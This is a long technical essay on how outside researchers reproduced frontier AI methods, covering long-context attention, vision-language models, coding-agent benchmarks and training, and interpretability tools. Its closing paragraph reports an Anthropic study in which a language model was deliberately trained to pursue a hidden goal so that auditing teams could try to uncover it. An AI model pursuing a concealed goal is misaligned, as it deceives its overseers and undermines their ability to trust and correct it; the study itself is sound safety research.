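A short calculation shows what he meant. Let d be the model's width, the number of activations in each token's residual stream, and let n be the number of tokens that the current token attends to. In each layer of a standard transformer, making the query, key and value and combining the results takes about 8d² operations. The feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, takes about 16d². Comparing the query with n keys takes 2nd operations, and mixing n values takes another 2nd. Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel (2023), in *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context*, use the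 same totals:

attention: 4nd

everything else: 24d²

Attention takes as much computation as the rest of the model when n = 6d, where n is the number of tokens and d is the model's width. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, so at that width the two are equal at 73,728 tokens. GPT-3 accepted only 2,048 tokens, and at that length attention adds less than 3 per cent to the computation. At a million tokens, attention in a model of the same width takes nearly 14 times as much computation as everything else.

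Douglas was therefore right about ordinary inputs, but not about inputs as long as those Google was advertising. In small models, attention also matches the rest of the computation at shorter input lengths. With a width of 4,096, typical of a model with 7 billion weights, this happens at about 25,000 tokens, which may be one reason academics worried more about attention than he did.

Memory is a separate problem. A model that is writing an answer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Suppose it has 80 layers, 8 sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers in each key or value, and 2 bytes per number, as Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights does:

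2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

327,680 bytes × 1 million tokens ≈ 328 gigabytes

The first 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. For a single user, this cache would fill more than four 80-gigabyte chips, before counting the weights. With full attention, the model also has to read the whole cache for every token it generates.

### Position rescaling

Even with enough memory, a model trained on short inputs usually fails on long ones because it wasn't trained on the later positions. Most open models encode position by rotation. They split each query and key into pairs of numbers and turn each pair, like a clock hand, by a fixed angle for every token. Comparing a query with a key then reflects how far apart the two tokens are.

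The hands turn at different speeds. In Llama 2, each key has 64 pairs, and hand i makes a full turn every

2π × 10,000^(i/64) tokens, for i from 0 to 63.

Llama 2 uses rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers at different speeds. The fastest pair completes a full turn in about 6 tokens and the slowest in about 54,000. Meta trained the model on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, so the slowest pair never turned more than 8 per cent of a circle during training. At position 100,000, that pair is at an angle that did not occur in training.

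*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023) proposes dividing every token's position by the same number. If the new limit is 32 times the old one, the model treats token 100,000 as position 3,125. A little fine-tuning then adapts the model to the change. But the division also slows the fastest-rotating parts of the position encoding, which the model needs to tell neighbouring tokens apart. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) reports that models extended in this way began to degrade at about 8 times their original length, even after fine-tuning.

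Peng and colleagues therefore slowed only the hands that needed it. Let r be the number of full turns that a hand makes within the original length:

- If r is above 32, leave the hand alone.
- If r is below 1, divide its speed by the extension factor s.
- If r is in between, use a mixture of the two speeds.

YaRN extends a model's context window by a factor s by lowering some of the rotation frequencies that encode token position. In Llama 2, it leaves 21 of the 64 frequencies unchanged, divides 18 by s and lowers the other 25 by a smaller factor. It also multiplies all attention scores by (0.1 ln s + 1)², a formula that Peng and colleagues fitted by experiment. For s = 32, the multiplier is about 1.8, which concentrates the model's attention on fewer tokens.

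"YaRN: Efficient Context Window Extension of Large Language Models" (2023) extended Llama 2's context window from 4,096 to 128,000 tokens in 600 training steps. This took about 2.5 billion tokens, roughly 0.1 per cent as much text as Llama 2's original training. The four researchers came from Nous Research, EleutherAI and the University of Geneva. They had tried out earlier versions in public, partly on Reddit, and Meta and Alibaba were already using some of these when the paper came out.

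### Ring Attention

YaRN helps a model use a long input but does nothing about the cost. Liu and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, had a solution to the memory problem in October 2023, four months before Google announced Gemini 1.5. They arranged the chips in a ring:

1. Split the input into blocks and give one block to each chip.
2. Have each chip compute the queries, keys and values for its own block.
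3. Have it compare its queries with the keys it holds, while sending those keys and values to the next chip and receiving another set from the previous one.
4. Repeat until every chip has seen every block.

Softmax needs the total over all tokens, but a chip can keep a running total and correct its earlier results as it goes, so the final answer is exact. The transfers take no extra time if the chips are busy for at least as long as the data takes to arrive. A block of c tokens needs 4dc² operations and 4cd bytes of transfer. If a chip performs F operations a second and the link carries B bytes a second, this requires

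4dc² / F ≥ 4cd / B, or c ≥ F / B.

For A100 chips with fast direct links, c comes to about 1,000 tokens. For A100s on a slower network, it comes to about 25,000.

Ring Attention spreads computation across chips. With 32 A100s, the Berkeley group could use it to train a model with 7 billion weights on inputs of over a million tokens, 32 times the previous limit. But the method doesn't reduce the total computation, and the group's cloud budget limited them to 512,000 tokens when they fine-tuned a model with 13 billion weights.

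In February 2024, Liu, Abbeel and colleagues released Large World Model, an open model with 7 billion weights that accepted a million tokens of text or video. A public method for reaching a million tokens therefore already existed when Bricken said that working methods were probably not being published. The model was much weaker than Gemini 1.5, and nobody outside Google knows whether Google used a similar method.

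### ProLong

Outsiders still had to find out what data to train a long-context model on. The most useful public study of this was *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, by Gao, Wettig and colleagues at Princeton (2024). They started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which Meta had trained on inputs of up to 8,000 tokens. They changed one thing at a time, training on about 5 billion tokens in each trial.

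They found that the usual tests misled developers. In one popular test, a model has to find a sentence hidden in a long text. A model made with an earlier recipe scored 100 per cent on this, but only 23.1 at ranking search results by relevance, compared with 37 for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size. Perplexity was also misleading, because it kept improving as the share of long documents rose to 100 per cent, while performance on realistic tasks got worse.

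The best mixture was 60 per cent long documents and 40 per cent short ones. The long part worked best as equal amounts of books and code repositories, with all the files of each repository joined into one document.

More surprisingly, training on inputs longer than the model would need made it better at shorter ones. After 4 billion more tokens of training, a model trained on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens scored 32.9 at ordering search results in inputs of 64,000, while a model kept at 64,000 throughout scored 28. One likely reason is that cutting a long document into pieces removes the connections between them.

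Short conversations were also enough for fine-tuning. When synthetic long examples made up half of Gao and colleagues' fine-tuning data, the average score fell from 55.7 to 43.3. Meta had used such examples for Llama 3.1, but its private fine-tuning dataset was far larger, so this result may not hold for a company with more data.

The final model, ProLong, accepts 512,000 tokens. It beat Llama 3.1 of the same size after long-context training on 5 per cent as many tokens. These are scores at 128,000 tokens:

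| Model | Average of seven kinds of task | Ordering search results |
|---|---|---|
| ProLong, 8 billion weights | 49.4 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.5 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 49.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.4 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4o | 64.8 | 50.0 |

ProLong was competitive with Meta's models but far behind Google's and OpenAI's. Those closed models were probably much larger, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from better long-context training.

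Outside testing also produced scores far below Google's near-perfect retrieval results. In the NoCha test, a model reads a recent novel and must correctly judge both of two contradictory claims about it. For novels of more than 180,000 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded 46.9 per cent of the time and ProLong 20.3 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

ProLong's final long-context training took 14,400 GPU-hours on H100 chips, or about $29,000 at $2 an hour. Each trial would have cost about $1,100 at the same price. A well-funded university group can afford that, and the ProLong group had cloud credits from Microsoft. Because the group released its data, others could build on the model in ways they could not with Llama 3.1, whose fine-tuning data Meta had not released. *Cache Me If You Can* (2025), which examined at which stage of training to apply a memory-saving method, used ProLong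 for this reason.

### Sparse attention

In ProLong, each token still attends to every earlier one. DeepSeek changed this in an experimental model of September 2025 and explained the method in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). A small extra network, the indexer, gives each earlier token a quick score, and the main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. The score is

I = w₁ ReLU(q₁ · k) + w₂ ReLU(q₂ · k) + …

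where k is a short key for the earlier token, and the queries q and weights w come from the current one. At the model's limit of about 131,000 tokens, the main attention has one sixty-fourth as many tokens to process. The indexer still has to look at all of them, but it is small and uses low-precision numbers.

DeepSeek started with an existing model and trained the indexer to predict where full attention would go, using 2.1 billion tokens. It then trained the whole model on 944 billion tokens, letting it attend only to the tokens the indexer selected. The new model did about as well as the old one on most tests and scored 4 points higher on an independent test of long inputs. A university could have invented the indexer, but nobody would have known whether it was safe to use in a large model without a run like the second stage, which used over 20 times as many tokens as ProLong and a model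 with 671 billion weights.

Publication also let other people look for weaknesses. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that the indexer runs separately in every layer and that the computation it needs still grows with the square of the input's length. For very long inputs, this becomes a significant part of the total computation, so the paper proposes sharing the indexer's choices between layers.

DeepSeek's next model accepts a million tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), some layers merge the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens, then attend to only a selection of the merged entries. Other layers merge many more tokens at a time and attend to all the merged entries. The most recent tokens also stay unmerged, which preserves fine detail nearby. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model uses 27 per cent as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10 per cent as much cache.

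Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, took a different approach in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that it announced in July 2026. According to *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the technical report, three of every four layers use Kimi Delta Attention and the rest use full attention. Kimi Delta Attention is a form of linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary. Douglas had told Patel that there was "a graveyard of ideas around attention" and had called linear attention a meme, though he thought such ideas worth exploring. Its use in Kimi K3 shows that academics who kept working on linear attention had chosen a better problem than his remark suggested.

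According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, the details Moonshot left out at launch included the number of weights used per token and the training data and methods. The later report gave the number of weights used per token as 104 billion.

By late 2026, outsiders had several working methods for inputs of a million tokens, with evidence from models of over a trillion weights. They also had DeepSeek's code for running its sparse attention, but much less of the training data. ProLong and Olmo 3 came with their data, while DeepSeek said only that V3.2's long-context training used the same kind of text as the previous model's. Bricken's claim was right about Google in March 2024, and Google's method for Gemini 1.5 is still unknown, but other groups' methods soon became public.

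### How a language model learns to see

In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, which could reply aloud to speech in about a third of a second on average. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained a single network on text, images and sound. A later safety document listed some broad kinds of data, such as web pages and licensed material. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, its architecture, the proportions of the data or how it converted sound and images into input for a transformer.

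Academics had by then published a much cheaper way to connect pictures to text. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft released LLaVA in April 2023 and LLaVA-1.5 that October. LLaVA-1.5 joins two existing networks, an image encoder and a language model:

1. The image encoder divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 small squares and produces a list of 1,024 numbers for each.
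2. A small network called a projector turns each list into one as long as those the language model uses for words, which is 5,120 numbers in the larger version.
3. The language model receives these 576 lists along with the tokens of the user's question and processes them in the same way.

The researchers first trained only the projector, on about 558,000 captioned pictures. They then trained the projector and the language model together on about 665,000 examples of questions, instructions and answers. Training took about a day on eight A100 chips, or roughly 200 GPU-hours. LLaVA-1.5 beat earlier published methods on 11 tests.

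It was so cheap because others had already paid to train its main components. The language model came from Meta's Llama family, and the image encoder was CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions. OpenAI released CLIP's weights in 2021 but not the 400 million image-text pairs used to train it.

### Who describes the pictures?

LLaVA also depended on OpenAI for its training examples. For the first version, the researchers gave GPT-4 the captions of pictures and the positions of objects in them, and GPT-4 wrote questions and answers without seeing the pictures. It could therefore miss anything the captions left out, or invent details. Later projects gave the pictures themselves to models such as GPT-4V, which wrote richer descriptions.

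Training data generated by a closed model is cheap, but it makes a project dependent on the company that owns the model. A new model trained on this data learns the closed model's mistakes and is unlikely to learn what the closed model missed. If the company changes its terms or withdraws the model, nobody can make more data of the same kind. Good results are also hard to interpret, because they may come from the new training method or from the closed model that generated the examples.

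Ai2 tried to build Molmo, released in September 2024, without using closed vision models. It asked people to describe each picture aloud for 60 to 90 seconds, then transcribed the recordings. People say more than they would type, and the recordings were evidence that nobody had pasted in a chatbot's description. Ai2 collected descriptions of about 712,000 pictures, along with 2.3 million examples of people pointing to things in pictures.

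The largest Molmo has 72 billion weights and came second to GPT-4o when people compared the models' answers. Ai2 released the data as well as the weights. But the largest model was built on an Alibaba language model, whose training data is private, and all the versions used CLIP.

Molmo 2, from December 2025, extends this to video, again with data that Ai2 made without closed vision models. The version with 8 billion weights scored 38.4 at pointing to things in videos, compared with 20 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Ai2 had made data specifically for this task, so the result is little evidence of how the two models compare in general. But it shows that a small open model can beat a leading closed one at a task if somebody has collected good examples of it.

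The largest open-weight models have moved away from attaching an image encoder at the end of training. Moonshot AI made *Kimi K2.5* (2026) by training its earlier text model on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed images and text. For K3, according to arxiviq, it also trained the image encoder from scratch. This approach is closer to the one OpenAI described for GPT-4o, and is far too expensive for a university.

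The method for training models to understand pictures and video is public, as are good data and the engineering for small models. There is less public evidence about large models. Ai2's Molmo 2 has at most 8 billion weights, and Moonshot did not release the trillions of mixed text and visual tokens it used to train K2.5, so outsiders can't tell which parts of Ai2's recipe would matter in a model a hundred times larger. They know even less about spoken conversation, the feature that made GPT-4o unusual, because OpenAI has never explained how it trained the model to do it.

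### SWE-bench and SWE-agent

Douglas thought unreliability was the reason agents had not yet succeeded. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes ten steps in a row only 35 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, that rises to 90 per cent. He told Patel that most academic tests used single problems and so did not measure reliability over many steps, but that SWE-bench was starting to measure it properly.

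Researchers at Princeton University published that test, SWE-bench, in October 2023, with 2,294 tasks from 12 public Python projects. In each task, the model gets a real report of a bug or missing feature, along with the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the report. A program then runs the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix, as well as older tests to check that nothing else broke. Anthropic's Claude 2, the best model at first, solved about 2 per cent of the tasks.

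Companies soon started using SWE-bench. It carried more weight than earlier coding tests because it used real changes to real software, according to Tessl's *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human programmers had checked.

In March 2024 the company Cognition announced Devin, a closed coding agent that solved 13.9 per cent of a random quarter of SWE-bench. Three weeks later the Princeton group released its own agent, SWE-agent, which solved 12.5 per cent of the full set with GPT-4 Turbo. The group used the existing model without further training and designed better tools for it, such as a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time and an editor that rejects changes with syntax errors. On a smaller set of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18 per cent with these tools and 11 per cent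 with an ordinary command line.

This research needed only API access, and it quickly made public something a company had kept to itself. But the tools mattered less as models improved. In 2025 the same group released a version of about a hundred lines that gives the model only a command line, and with Claude Sonnet 4 it solved about 65 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. When Anthropic reported 77.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, it described the two simple tools it had used, one for running commands and one for editing files. By then most of the skill came from training the model to use the tools, and Anthropic did not describe the tasks it used for that training.

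### Training an agent

To train an agent by reinforcement learning, a developer needs thousands of tasks, a safe place to attempt each one and a way to check the result. SWE-smith, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere released in spring 2025, creates such tasks automatically. It sets up a working copy of a software project and adds bugs until some of its tests fail. The agent then has to find and fix the bugs. The researchers made 50,000 tasks from 128 projects.

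They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt some of these and fine-tuned an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on about 5,000 of its successful attempts. The fine-tuned model solved 40.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. The tasks were independent of any company, but the project still relied on a company's model for its demonstrations, as LLaVA had.

Moonshot gave the first detailed account of how a company made data to teach a very large model to use tools. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with a trillion weights, 32 billion of them in use for each token. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools and generated about 20,000 synthetic ones. It then created agents with different sets of tools, and tasks with written criteria for success. According to Moonshot's announcement of the model, simulated users then talked to the agents, and another language model judged each attempt against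 the criteria and discarded the bad ones.

This can produce any amount of data, but simulated users may behave unlike real ones, and bad examples get through when the judge is wrong. So Moonshot also used real environments for some tasks, such as running code. For tasks with no checkable answer, such as writing, the model graded its own work against written criteria.

The report also describes a problem Moonshot met when training K2 at scale. Moonshot used an optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights) called Muon, and found that attention scores could grow until training became unstable. It added QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights that make queries and keys when the scores get too large, and then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss. Others could try this at once, and *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another model, describes early experiments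 in which QK-Clip shrank the key weights faster than training could restore them, until they were nearly zero.

Moonshot kept its training examples private, but others built public ones. *TOUCAN* (2025) contains 1.5 million examples of tool use in real software environments, and *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) covers methods for producing such data.

DeepSeek went further into the details. It reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that it trained on about 85,000 agent tasks:

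| Kind of task | Number | Where the agent worked |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real search tools |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real projects |
| Solving problems with code | 5,908 | Real programming notebooks |
| General tasks | 4,417 | 1,827 artificial environments |

An AI agent made the general tasks by building a small database and some tools, then writing a problem and a program to check the answer. One task is to plan a three-day trip without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, under spending limits that depend on the price of the hotel. Such a plan is hard to find but quick for a program to check. The tasks were difficult enough to be useful. On a sample of 50, DeepSeek's earlier model solved 12 per cent and the best closed model solved 62 per cent.

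DeepSeek trained on all this with GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation that other researchers had criticised. It also published several fixes for problems that arise only in large systems. One concerns mixture-of-experts models, in which part of the network selects the groups of weights, called experts, that process each token. Companies generate answers with one program and train with another, and small differences between the two can lead to different experts being selected. Training then adjusts weights that weren't used to generate the answer. DeepSeek records which experts were used during generation and uses the same ones in training, which it found crucial for keeping training stable. It could take an academic group months to identify the cause of this problem.

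DeepSeek also disclosed that reinforcement learning and the other stages after pretraining cost more than 10 per cent as much as pretraining itself. It said that too little spending on those stages was one reason open models had fallen behind on complex tasks. Academics can use the methods in the report, but few can afford that much training.

In January 2026, Ai2 released SERA, a family of open coding agents meant to be cheaper to train, along with their data and training code. To produce the training data, a language model changes a software project and describes the change. It then tries to reproduce the change from the description alone, and Ai2 keeps the attempts that overlap enough with the original. The method doesn't need working tests, so it can use almost any project. The version with 32 billion weights solved about 54 per cent of SWE-bench Verified after training that cost roughly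 $2,000. Its demonstrations came from GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and keep.

### What is left of SWE-bench

The scores on SWE-bench Verified rose so high that they stopped being informative.

| System | Date | Test | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | October 2023 | Full SWE-bench | 2% |
| SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | Full SWE-bench | 12.5% |
| SWE-smith's model, 32 billion weights | Spring 2025 | Verified | 40.2% |
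| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Verified | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Verified | 73.1% |
| SERA, 32 billion weights | January 2026 | Verified | 54% |

In February 2026, OpenAI called the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified increasingly contaminated in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The benchmark's tasks come from public projects, so the real fixes can end up in a model's training data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google had memorised some of these fixes. The Decoder also suggested that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, since a contaminated test can inflate the scores of its rivals, especially the makers of open models.

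OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, while SWE-bench Verified has 500, all in Python, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. But scores on this test are also nearing the maximum. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

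The 4-point gap between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is therefore weak evidence of which was better at programming. On newer tests of tool use, V3.2 trailed closed models by varying margins. It scored 35.2 per cent on Tool-Decathlon, compared with 38.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 38 on MCP-Mark, compared with 50.9 for GPT-5. DeepSeek wrote that the gap between open and closed models seemed to be growing.

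Seven months later, Kimi K3 came much closer. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) ranks it second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of long office projects. On at least one kind of agent task, keeping methods private had not given the leading companies a lasting advantage.

### A fully open agent

*K2-Horizon* (November 2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, is the most complete public account of training an agent so far. It describes six fully open models, which are unrelated to Moonshot's similarly named ones. The largest has 375 billion weights and uses 23 billion for each token. The university released 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs and the code.

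The university extended the context in stages to 512,000 tokens and included records of agents at work in the training data from the first stage. It then made five copies of the model and trained each by reinforcement learning on one area: search, office work, tool use, science, or following instructions and declining to answer when appropriate. It merged the five by combining their weights, which took a few minutes and kept most of what each had learned. A last round of fine-tuning dealt with the remaining weaknesses, such as poor performance with unfamiliar agent software.

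Other groups can also learn from the report what went wrong. Long training on agent tasks made the small models likely to get stuck repeating themselves, and the university fixed this by training them on examples of their own loops. Training the smallest model on mathematics alone made its answers less varied, so the university alternated mathematics with programming. Four of the models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe, so outsiders can study how an effect changes with model size.

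The largest model scored 65.3 per cent on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use. That was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and close to GPT-5.6 Luna, though OpenAI had newer models by then. The largest model did less well on expert-level science.

The 21.6 terabytes in this release are only the pretraining data. For the later stages, where the model learned to act as an agent, the university released the programs that made the data but not the data itself. Another group that can pay for the computing can use these programs to generate similar but not identical data.

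Of the three subjects, agents changed most after the interview. Outsiders now have working methods, much of the engineering, and evidence from models with hundreds of billions of weights or more. They also have public data, though most of it is artificial or comes from public software projects. DeepSeek's tasks came from the same kinds of sources, and none came from real conversations with users. Companies with popular coding agents have records of what people ask for and where the agents fail. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published such records, the tasks used to train their best agents, or the amount of reinforcement learning involved. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the companies' remaining lead comes from better methods and how much from better data or more computing power.

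## Interpretability from outside after its methods were questioned, 2025 to 2026

By mid-2024, an outsider could study a model's features cheaply if someone else had already computed them. Over the next two years, researchers began to doubt whether those features were worth computing. They tested these doubts mostly on open models, at a cost many university groups could afford. Meanwhile, the companies released more tools than before, but then changed their research goals.

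### Circuit tracing

A sparse autoencoder lists the features active at one place in a model but doesn't show how they lead to the answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on this problem. *Circuit Tracing* sets out a method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models.

The main obstacle was the feed-forward part of each layer, where the effect of one feature depends on which others are present. Anthropic replaced this part with a transcoder, which has the same design as a sparse autoencoder but takes the activations entering the feed-forward part and predicts the ones that come out. The error term in its loss is ‖y − ŷ‖², where y is the true output and ŷ the prediction. In Anthropic's version, a feature can also add to the output of every later layer, so one feature can replace a long chain of near-copies.

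The rest of the method works on one prompt at a time:

1. Put the transcoder in place of every feed-forward part. Anthropic calls the result a replacement model.
2. Add the transcoder's errors back in, so that the replacement model gives exactly the original output for this prompt.
3. Hold attention at the pattern it had in the original run. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens of the prompt and the errors.
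4. Draw the contributions as arrows and delete the ones that hardly affect the answer.

The drawing is called an attribution graph. Each contribution is the earlier feature's strength times the weight of its connection to the later feature. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from a feature for Texas, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from a feature for capital cities, and −0.3 from the errors. The total is 2, and the Texas feature contributes three quarters of that.

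Anthropic found a graph much like this when it asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. But the graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same answer in a different way, so Anthropic then intervened in Claude itself. When it suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlighted Anthropic's finding that Claude used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

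The method has large gaps. Without the correction in step 2, the replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. Step 3 takes the attention pattern as given, so the graph can't show why the model attended to one word and not another. Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. In July 2025, Anthropic published a toy example in which a transcoder misrepresents the mechanism of the network it imitates.

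### The tools reach open models

Outsiders could read all this in March but had no transcoders and no software for drawing the graphs. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for popular open-weight models, and Neuronpedia provided a website for exploring the graphs. Participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme led the project with Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. The programme pays people from outside the company to do research with Anthropic's staff.

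The tool first supported Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The transcoders for Gemma came from Google's Gemma Scope, so the tool combined free work from two companies. It could run on a free online notebook with 15 gigabytes of graphics memory. A student could now draw a graph for a prompt like the one about Dallas, suppress a feature and see whether the answer changed.

Other groups soon tried the method. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire, a start-up that specialises in interpretability, applied it to a mechanism that earlier researchers had worked out, so its graph could be checked against a known answer. Contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and Goodfire also produced a joint survey, *The Circuits Research Landscape*, which Shallow Review lists in *Reverse engineering*.

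In October 2025, Zheng Zhao of the University of Edinburgh and colleagues at Meta trained a classifier to detect reasoning errors from the shapes of attribution graphs, which Anthropic had not done. They drew graphs for individual reasoning steps in Llama 3.1 8B. The classifier could often tell correct steps from incorrect ones, and changing single features corrected some of the mistakes. But errors in arithmetic and logic produced different patterns, so a classifier trained on one kind of problem did not work well on another.

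### AxBench

Circuit tracing relies on the assumption that features are useful units. In January 2025, a team mostly from Stanford had published a test that cast doubt on this. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods at detecting a concept in a text and at steering a model to bring the concept into its answers.

They used Gemma Scope's autoencoders for two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the existing descriptions of the autoencoders' features. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote texts that contained each concept, and the Gemma models supplied ordinary answers without it. Each concept had 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. An example cost less than $0.00006, so the training data for a concept cost less than one cent.

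One of the simple methods, difference in means, subtracts the average activations of the texts without the concept from the average for the texts with it:

w = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

To detect the concept, the researcher multiplies a new text's activations by w, number by number, and adds up the products. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of w to its activations as it generates text.

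For detection, Wu and colleagues used harder examples too. A text might contain a word related to the concept but in another sense. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The total was the harmonic mean of the three:

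score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. An answer that keeps repeating the concept and ignores the question gets 0 for following instructions, and so 0 overall.

| Method | Detection, average | Steering, average out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
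| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Asking the model to mention a concept worked more than five times as well as amplifying the matching autoencoder feature. A method that used only a few subtractions also detected concepts better than Google's autoencoders, which had taken an enormous amount of computing to train.

The detection test put autoencoders at a disadvantage that the table doesn't show. The other trained methods learned from 144 labelled examples, while the autoencoder relied on a language model's description, which could be wrong. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the autoencoder's detection score rose to 0.917, but its steering score didn't improve. So most of the detection gap came from bad descriptions.

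### Can better labels rescue steering?

Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov argued later in 2025 that a feature can respond to a concept without having much influence on what the model writes. They scored features by their effect on the output and kept those that scored high, which made steering two to three times as effective. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports the related finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will work.

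In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), of the Technical University of Denmark, labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active mostly in posts with that tag, and in most of those posts. They dropped rare tags and features with little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, since there is no reason why all features should need the same strength.

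Steering with these features came close to AxBench's reference score for LoRA but fell short of prompting. The comparison favours the autoencoders, because the 50 matches were the best of a very large number, while Wu and colleagues chose concepts at random. A developer who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find no feature that matches it. Still, Jørgensen and Hansen show that some features are much better controls than AxBench's results suggested. They also point out that prompting has an advantage because the model's maker trained it to follow instructions.

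For most of the sites, the whole experiment ran within 24 hours on one machine with H100 chips, and the researchers had developed the code on a consumer graphics card. An outside group had used features that Google released for free to challenge another outside group's finding.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, the Google DeepMind team that had made Gemma Scope, including Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, also reported problems. They wanted to know whether features would help to recognise harmful requests, especially ones unlike those in the training set. In theory, a feature for harmful intent might be more robust than a classifier that had learned incidental patterns in its training data.

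They compared features with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a layer's activations and classifies a request as harmful if the total is high enough. The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of requests. A classifier that used a single feature couldn't fit its training data. One that used about 20 features could, and it did well on new requests of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar kinds. Training the autoencoders on conversations instead of ordinary text closed about half the gap.

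This result is stronger evidence against the autoencoders than AxBench's detection scores. The researchers used labelled data to choose the features, so bad descriptions can't explain the result. One likely cause is that autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly and lose information that a probe can still use.

The team said it would give lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. Results from one task aren't enough to show that, but researchers based mainly at MIT had reached a similar conclusion in February after testing probes on 113 datasets. They tried conditions in which the autoencoders' features might be expected to help, such as very little data or many wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage.

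### What features may still be good for

These tests all begin with a concept somebody has already named. In June 2025, Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues at Berkeley and Cornell replied that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering concepts nobody has thought to look for. By contrast, researchers can train a probe for harmful intent only after deciding to look for it and collecting examples.

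Members of the same group had built a tool that works this way. It trains an autoencoder on numerical summaries of texts, finds features that predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines got more clicks, and has a language model describe them. A researcher can then test each description as a hypothesis on new data. Features had also helped Google DeepMind's team discover faults in its datasets, according to its negative report.

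In the same month as DeepMind's report, Anthropic tested whether four teams could discover a hidden goal that it had trained a language model to pursue. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal, in some cases with the help of sparse autoencoders. The fourth could only send the model questions, and failed. Since the successful teams had several tools and could search the training data, the contest is better evidence for the value of access than for any one method.

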